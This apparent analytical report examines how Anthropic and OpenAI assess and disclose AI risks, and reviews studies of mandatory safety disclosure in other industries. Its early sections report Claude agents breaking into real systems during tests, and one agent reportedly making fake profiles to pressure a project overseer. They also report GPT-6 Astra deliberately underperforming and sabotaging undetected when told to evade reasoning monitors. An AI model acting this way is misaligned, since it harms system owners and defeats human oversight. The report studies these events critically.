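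Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, although its system cards had described milder examples. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no solution within the permitted limits. Impossible tasks contributed to OpenAI's incident too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

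Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude's written reasoning expressed a belief that the targets were simulated. It later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When researchers reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One new type of monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for recklessness would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This is a problem for any risk assessment that relies on monitors to catch a misbehaving model, as Anthropic's does.

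According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst.

### Everyday harms outside the verdicts

A chatbot can encourage someone to harm themselves, or become a lonely teenager's main emotional support, without changing any of the verdicts described so far. Anthropic addresses these concerns through its usage policy and other research, not in its risk reports, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't include them in its three areas. Both companies could be right about catastrophic risk while their products harm many people in other ways.

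OpenAI does publish tests for some of these harms, in parts of its system cards that do not count towards the Preparedness ratings. For GPT-5.6, it simulated long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance with users designed to be difficult, and measured how often the model's replies complied with its policies. It also had Sol rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counted the violations. It forecast that 0.02% of replies would break its mental health rules, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5, and that 0.07% would contain disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05%. OpenAI concluded that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk.

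Even a rate as small as 0.02% means 200,000 replies in a billion. Safeguards outside the model, which the forecasts don't count, might stop some of those replies from reaching users.

Unlike a verdict of "low", forecasts like these can be checked against measurements. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the result with the model's real replies. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer problems. Forecasts about bioweapons are much harder to test, which means that companies' main verdicts leave out the harms they can assess most reliably.

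The tests can still miss harm because they count individual replies that break a rule. A person could become dependent on a chatbot over several months without any single reply being unacceptable. Tests aimed at teenagers also came late. OpenAI included its first dedicated evaluations for users under 18 in an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, nearly four years after it launched ChatGPT.

Sexual image abuse, such as making fake nude pictures of a classmate, is even harder to find in these assessments. OpenAI excluded conversations containing images from its forecasts, and its image tests for GPT-5.6 measured how the model responded to pictures that users supplied. Neither the forecasts nor the tests would show how easily someone could use an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person.

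### Weak assessments, or a process that works?

These cases could be evidence that the assessments are weak. In the first two, the companies understood reasonably well what their models could do but were wrong about their own operations. Anthropic wrongly assumed that its filters were on and its test environments were sealed, and OpenAI's staff saw a warning but didn't pass it on.

Outsiders also prompted many of the discoveries. A tip exposed the contractors' misuse of the access key. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to three of Claude's break-ins, and preparing for METR's investigation led it to the fourth. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed the separate incident from its own testing. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, a Mythos 5 agent in that incident reportedly created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing a software project. OpenAI's monitoring detected its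 agents, but not until three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Anthropic claimed that its monitoring would catch a seriously misbehaving model, and Mowshowitz asked whether the company could be sure of that.

On a more favourable view, a working process should produce corrections like these. Anthropic publicly revised a verdict only six months old. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because the August edition contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to reveal. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI let outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days. Both companies also changed their practices. Anthropic now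 blocks attempts to escape from a test as they happen, and OpenAI extended its monitoring for misalignment to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools.

The two views are compatible, since a company can be both careless and candid. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the leaks of written reasoning into training and thanks Anthropic for reporting them. Corrections are good evidence of candour but poor evidence that few errors remain, because a company that never looked for errors would have no corrections to publish and would appear safer than Anthropic.

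Anthropic's candour also had limits. Before publishing the August report, it gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. The model's review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had entirely removed an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but said it had not had time to address two of them in more detail. Mythos 5 is a Claude model, so it is not an independent judge of Claude, though its criticisms here went against the company.

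The misses matter more than the corrections in judging whether the assessments found the hazards. Anthropic changed two verdicts because of these events, both towards greater risk. If the February verdicts had allowed enough room for undiscovered faults, the company would not have had to raise them after finding a few.

The case for publishing is stronger. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to stop its tests within two days and to find victims who didn't know that Claude had broken into their systems. This is unusually clear evidence that one company's openness can change what another does. However, OpenAI had disclosed an incident that Hugging Face had already made public, not a risk assessment. Anthropic disclosed its filter gap partly to get other developers to check for the same fault. When The Next Web covered the report, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.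 Rivals may have checked anyway, since a company that found nothing would have had little to announce.

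## Whether an assessment changes what the company releases

An assessment that finds a hazard prevents harm only if the people who control the release act on it. METR counted nine companies that had stated conditions under which they would hold back a model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to hold one back, alone or with one colleague.

### Who receives the assessment, and who can overrule it

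Anthropic's experts draft each risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 edition), the report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a decision to the leadership. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group.

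| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| The board's role | Learns of the decision afterwards, and must approve it only if the company relies heavily on comparisons with rivals | Can review and reverse the decision |
| What follows from crossing a threshold | Safeguards, research or disclosure, depending on the threat | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

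Neither board has to approve an ordinary release. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a different schedule from its models, so they rarely coincide with a launch. The company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions, but no finding automatically stops a release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the lack of an automatic stop the policy's most important omission. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, counts it as an advantage, and Mowshowitz accepts that it makes candid reports more likely. People have less reason to soften a report that can't stop a launch, but the launch may then go ahead whatever they find.

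### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

The best evidence that a framework changed a release comes from May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections called ASL-3. These include filters against chemical and biological misuse and tighter security around the model's files. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the ASL-3 protections were in place.

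Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic said at the time that it was still working this out and that such evaluations were "inherently challenging". The inconclusive assessment was enough to change the release because the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was safely below the threshold, which it could no longer do.

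Anthropic (2026) says that it developed its filters to comply with the policy. The timing supports this, because in October 2024, seven months before the launch, the company published a plan for four layers of defence: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The policy therefore had much of its effect before anyone had tested Opus 4, by giving staff a reason to build safeguards that no model yet needed.

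Publication probably helped too, since a launch without the promised protections would have been an obvious breach. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies later built comparable biological filters. The companies might have taken these steps anyway as their models improved.

The protections had gaps. From 14 May 2025, Anthropic no longer required its security standard to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to it. Anthropic later discovered that the filters were not running on its contractors' platforms.

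### Two models that Anthropic kept from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders of critical software before any general release. It seems to have restricted access because of the risk of cyberattacks. If so, its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3 of the policy, in force since February, no longer mentioned cyber operations. Earlier versions had listed them only as an ability under assessment. Anthropic may well have acted on its test results, but it was not following a threshold in its main safety policy.

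Anthropic told Axios that Model 2, the more capable model it described in August, is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). It gave no safety reason, though the decision could easily be mistaken for a judgment that the model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic's staff also use Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data, so keeping it from customers does nothing to reduce the risk that it misbehaves inside the company.

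The August risk report therefore recorded a decision that Anthropic had apparently made for other reasons. Publishing the report still had some value, because outsiders probably would not otherwise have known that the model existed.

### OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's response to Astra is the most detailed public example of a company reaching its own highest threshold. OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity, and said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

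| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities initially limited to a small group of testers |

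Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. It isn't clear that the assessment caused the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for it, the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in specifically, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause as following the break-in.

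The dates also suggest that the break-in was OpenAI's main reason for the pause. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, as the company's wording implies, it had begun by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The early test results may have contributed, but the break-in had already given OpenAI a good reason to stop.

The assessment's effect on monitoring is much clearer. After the break-in, OpenAI had begun to require monitoring of training and tests in which capable models used tools. Once it concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools, and it attributes this change directly to the finding. The change was expensive, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

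Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. Its framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some work but continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It could argue that these controls were the safeguards it had to specify. But in 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it still described that update as a future task. Outsiders can make this criticism because OpenAI published the rule sixteen months before it had to apply it.

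OpenAI justified the release by arguing that its safeguards were now sufficient. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never did. About one in twelve attempts to trick Astra still got past the model's own training, although OpenAI has further filters behind it.

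One finding counted against releasing Astra. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that this evidence came largely from tests in which the company had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI published this explanation on the day of the release, too late for outsiders to influence the decision.

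OpenAI's openness did not noticeably slow its main rival, Anthropic, either. A week after the first announcement about Astra, Axios reported that Anthropic was not broadly slowing its development.

### Rewritten thresholds

A company whose model is close to a threshold can add safeguards, delay the release or change the threshold. Some changes to thresholds are reasonable, because companies wrote their policies before they knew how models' abilities would develop. However, companies have also tended to make these changes just as the old wording was becoming difficult to satisfy.

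Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the clearest case. Under its 2025 policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised for models of this strength.

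Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3 of the policy. The remaining threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, was much higher, and Anthropic no longer promised to produce the same kind of case. On 8 July, the company changed the definition again to exclude cases where AI tools kept progress constant when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might just continue in such cases, whereas the threshold was meant to capture runaway acceleration. The change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, in which Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold.

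Anthropic's reasoning makes sense if the only concern is sudden acceleration, but a higher threshold also postpones other duties. Anthropic's promises to delay development in certain circumstances apply only once a model crosses the threshold and so counts as "highly capable". Its minimum requirement for outside review also applies only then, and depends on how much Anthropic has redacted as well.

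The change to the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May is harder to judge. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing make novel chemical or biological weapons. It now covers only models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world. A model that halves the time a team needs but can't replace its leading specialist could have crossed the old threshold but wouldn't cross the new one.

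Anthropic says it wanted the wording to match the threat more closely. The revised threshold is stricter in that it covers less destructive weapons, but a model must do more to meet it. According to Mowshowitz, version 3 referred to weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19. The current policy includes weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

The practical stakes were also fairly low. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to extending its existing protections to more kinds of biological work and to sharing policy recommendations with governments, but it doesn't require a pause.

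Anthropic had previously changed its rules after failing to meet them. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area its tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin it had promised. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy, published at the same time, extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, including that rushing made tests worse, but they also made its rules easier to meet.

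### Competitors and the promise to pause

A company can also keep its thresholds but relax the safeguards they require. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account when judging risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some described this vaguely. Microsoft, for instance, said only that it considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models.

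OpenAI's clause is more precise. If a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use another company's model. OpenAI did not rely on this argument when it released Astra.

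Williams and colleagues think the reasoning is weaker than it looks. A company would need to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, yet Anthropic had trouble establishing how capable even its own Opus 4 was. Some harms, such as damage to users' mental health, also grow with the number of people using poorly protected models. And an attacker may be able to combine two models to do something neither could do alone.

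Small concessions can also add up. Suppose companies take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each time the total risk rises by 5% (an invented figure), which the company considers too small to matter. After ten such decisions, the risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6, times what it was at the start.

Anthropic broadened its clause over time. In 2023 the company would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but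 kept a narrower exception for security.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped the commitment that the clause had qualified. It had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 no longer contained this promise. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- If one careful developer paused and others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.
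- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a pause would have been hard to justify to anyone else.
- Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to build. The security needed to stop the most capable state hackers, for example, was "currently not possible" according to the research organisation RAND.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving highly capable models. The first is when it has a clear lead, and the second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Mowshowitz points out that this leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified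 that it remained free to do so.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, mainly because breaking the promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. They later accepted the decision, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and partly because the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They thought openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then using the escape clause. They also welcomed the risk reports that came with the new policy, but worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

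OpenAI's pause six months later is some evidence against the claim that no company can stop without losing too much ground to its rivals. OpenAI held up important training for at least two weeks and still released Astra within a month of its first warning. The pause is much weaker evidence that a company could stop for a year while its rivals carried on, the situation Anthropic was worried about.

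### Scores for promises and for follow-through

Individual cases can mislead, so some researchers have graded many companies against the same criteria. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on promises the companies made in 2023, using 30 indicators and public evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero for protecting their models' files from theft.

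These results are two years old, and a zero doesn't necessarily mean a company had poor security. The researchers could credit only what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept its promise in private would have scored the same as one that ignored it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure what companies promise, so a company could raise its score by writing a stricter framework and then not following it. Anthropic's decision to drop a promise it doubted it could keep would probably lower its score.

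A more direct test would compare what a company planned to release before an assessment with what it released afterwards. Companies rarely publish the earlier plan. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the Astra release but didn't give the original date, so outsiders can't work out how much time the assessment added.

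## What measured studies say about publishing risk information

Researchers can measure the effect of publication more directly in some older industries. In these industries, a law required some companies but not similar ones to publish safety information, and there are counts of injuries, spills or illnesses for both groups.

The results are mixed. In three industries, researchers found that harm, or a close proxy for it, fell by between a tenth and a third. But one famous success has mostly not held up, and some organisations improved their published figures without becoming safer.

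### From a published fact to a safer product

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen policies that force organisations to publish specific facts, such as how much a factory pollutes or how easily a car rolls over. It describes disclosure as a cycle that can break at any step. An organisation publishes a fact, readers notice and understand it, and some of them act differently, for example by buying another car. The organisation then sees how readers respond and changes its product.

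They also distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. A nutrition label has effects if shoppers buy different cookies because of it, but it is effective only if their diets become healthier. In the same way, a risk report could lead to critical articles and a more carefully worded report the next year while the danger stayed the same.

According to Fung and colleagues, three things determine whether readers use what they are given:

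- Readers must expect the information to help with a choice they really have. A restaurant's hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant.
- It must reach them in a convenient form when and where they decide. A grade in a restaurant window does this, but few home buyers will read a technical report on local pollution.
- They must understand it. American employers have to post safety sheets about hazardous chemicals, and one study found that workers grasped only about 60% of what the sheets contained.

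The safety sheets also failed because workers who understood them perfectly still had to change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

American mines provide the cleanest test of publicity because the information was already public. Since 2000, the federal mine safety regulator had posted each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress then used the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, to make mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, list their serious safety violations in their financial reports too. These companies also had four business days to announce any "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for the gravest hazards.

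Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to do this with 23,533 whose owners did not, using records from 2002 to 2013. They used a method called difference-in-differences, on which most of the studies in this field rely:

Effect = (after − before, at affected mines) − (after − before, at other mines)

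Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that changed all mines equally, such as better equipment. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the affected mines relative to the others. Serious injuries, meaning those that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept a miner off work for at least a week, fell by 13%. The affected mines averaged about 1.45 serious injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so the law prevented roughly one serious injury a year for every 530 full-time workers.

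Minor violations, which owners did not have to disclose, also fell at these mines, and so did injuries, which are much harder to hide. These declines suggest that serious violations did not fall only because inspectors went easier on the mines, knowing that investors would now see a serious violation.

The main weakness is that the affected mines mostly belonged to publicly traded companies and the others to private ones, and the disaster itself may have alarmed public companies more. Christensen and colleagues checked for this by looking at a 2006 law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups reacted to that law in the same way, which makes this alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

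Improving safety also added labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue, because coal output per hour of work fell by 7.1% at the affected mines relative to the others.

Repeating public information in financial reports could have an effect because few people visited the regulator's website, which often listed a mine under a subsidiary's name, so readers could not easily tell which company was responsible. The financial reports grouped violations by company, and senior managers had to certify them. After a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.4% over two days, or 2% if the order was its first. Before the law, when such orders appeared only on the website, prices did not measurably react. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* adds that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company announced an order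 itself. The price evidence is weaker than the injury evidence because some of it passes only a lenient statistical test.

### Fracking and water quality

Fracking releases oil and gas by forcing fluid into deep rock, and brings large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater to the surface. From around 2010, many American states made companies disclose the location, operator and chemicals of each new well. Many observers doubted that this would change companies' behavior, because water customers can't punish a driller by shopping elsewhere and scientists can't easily trace pollution in a stream to one operator.

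*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) combined data on 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 water measurements from 2006 to 2019. Because states introduced their disclosure rules at different times, the researchers could compare areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each rule. Concentrations of four salts typical of fracking wastewater fell by 9% to 14%, although the result for one, bromide, was generally too uncertain to count.

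Salt levels usually spike three to six months after drilling begins, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater. After the rules took effect, that spike shrank by 22%, and spills became less likely. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells and produced as much from each one as before, so most of the improvement came from more careful handling of wastewater.

Unlike most of the others, this study uses pollution data that the companies did not supply, so they could not have made the water look cleaner by filling in a form differently. The main doubt is whether the fall in pollution was caused by something else that changed in the same states at the same time. Bonetti and colleagues found no similar fall in pollutants unrelated to fracking, or in areas with only conventional drilling, and controlling for other fracking rules did not change their conclusions. Salt is also only a proxy for harm,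 since the study did not measure anyone's health.

Local pressure seems to explain much of the fall in pollution. After the rules came in, local newspapers covered fracking's environmental effects more, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved most in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group. Those counties may differ from others in ways that also affect water quality, so the role of pressure is less certain than the fall in pollution.

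### Drinking-water reports

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to produce an annual report for their customers that lists any violations of drinking-water standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%.

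Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis with 46,900 suppliers across the country. Health-related violations fell by about a third and stayed lower for at least four years, when the data ended. Suppliers with more than 500 customers had averaged about 0.127 such violations a year, so a one-third drop means about one fewer violation a year for every 24 suppliers.

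The national study supports the general finding from Massachusetts but not the importance of mailing. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only had to provide a report on request, those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with 10,000 or more had to mail it. The dependable effect appeared at the 500-customer threshold. Mailing may have had an additional effect, but the evidence for this was much less robust.

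Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned from measuring and reporting their own performance. Customers can't switch to another water company, and the effect was no larger in richer or Democratic-voting areas, so market or political pressure is a less likely explanation. If they are right, most of the benefit came from the assessment itself.

However, the smallest suppliers, which served as the comparison group, had to write reports too. If writing a report were enough to cause the improvement, they should have improved as well. The difference between the groups therefore suggests that publication caused it, unless small suppliers took less care over their reports or had less capacity to act on what they learned.

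The other weakness is that suppliers and state officials recorded the violations themselves. A federal audit estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-related violations to the national database. Earlier research had also found that some suppliers chose their water samples to avoid detecting violations. If the new reports encouraged more of this, part of the recorded improvement was not a real drop in violations.

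### The restaurant grades that seemed to prevent food poisoning

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C to display in their windows. Five years later, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Fung and colleagues made the grades their model of good disclosure because the grades were simple and people could see them when choosing where to eat. Nearly 30 places, including New York City and South Korea, later adopted restaurant grading.

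In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the 20% result from Los Angeles using a much longer run of records. They found that Southern California had just been through one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, caused mainly by contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch. The original study covered only 1995 to 1999, so it captured the end of the outbreak but not the start.

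Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella cases fell in almost the same way:

| Year | Los Angeles County (cases per 100,000 people) | Orange County (cases per 100,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties and found the same "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. The original analysis also relied on the assumption that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but their trends differed. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used Southern California for comparison, the effect disappeared.

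Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their result in a published reply. They showed that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That explanation would have to account for cases falling twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles in 1998, and for both counties already improving before the grades existed.

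The grades may still have had an effect. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues warned that better methods can't reliably detect even a large effect on hospital admissions. Los Angeles had only about 213 salmonella admissions a year, so a 20% fall would be about 43 cases. Food poisoning comes in outbreaks, which can make the yearly number swing enough to hide a fall of that size. One outbreak in 2014 put about 186 Californians in hospital. If cases were independent, chance would typically move the yearly number by only about 15 in either direction, and a 20% fall would stand out.

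Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the original study's other two findings, that grades raised inspection scores and changed where people ate. *Digitizing Disclosure* provides separate evidence that diners respond to scores. When the review site Yelp displayed hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12%. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to earn another. Scores can also rise because inspectors become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego. So the early steps of the cycle may work well, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill.

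### Better figures without less harm

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in these two states with patients elsewhere. Hospitals performed fewer bypasses on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not count. Patients also became better matched to hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, treatment cost more and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. They limited this conclusion to the short run, and hospitals or the report cards may have improved later.

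A hospital's published death rate can fall while more people die. In an invented example, a hospital operates on 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 2% risk of dying, and 10 very ill ones, who each have a 15% risk. It can expect 3.3 deaths, a rate of 3.3%. If it turns the very ill patients away, its published rate falls to 2%. But if their risk rises to 25% without the operation, the expected number of deaths among the same 100 people rises to 4.3. Adjusting the report cards for how ill patients were could only partly correct for this, because doctors know things about their patients that a formula leaves out.

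A 1986 law requires American factories to report how much of certain chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell greatly, and supporters often credited the publicity. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the air had not always improved as much as the reports implied. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in the reported figures followed an unnatural pattern, which suggests that some factories reported inaccurately.

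A factory also has to report only if it uses more than a threshold amount of a chemical. A factory that cuts its use by a few per cent, from just above the threshold to just below, can stop reporting, and its releases then appear to have fallen by 100%. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could account for as much as 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The rest of the decline may well have been real, but we can't tell from the published totals how much of it was.

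### An early test with AI products

The closest thing to a measured study in AI concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ and named all three companies. The products were far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested them later that year and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

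| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, both much higher than the named companies' rates by then. This suggests that being named led companies to improve, but there was no earlier measurement of Amazon or Kairos, so nobody knows whether they were improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their products to the kind of photographs in the test.

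Lower error rates left open whether anyone should use such software, because police could still misuse an accurate product. In 2020, after the murder of George Floyd and protests about policing, IBM left the general facial recognition business and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed gender. The audits contributed to the debate behind these decisions, but their influence can't be separated from that of the protests.

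The audit had advantages that company risk assessments lack. Outsiders used the same test for every company and produced numbers that anyone could compare. The companies could also fix the problem cheaply, mostly with better data.

### How AI risk assessments compare

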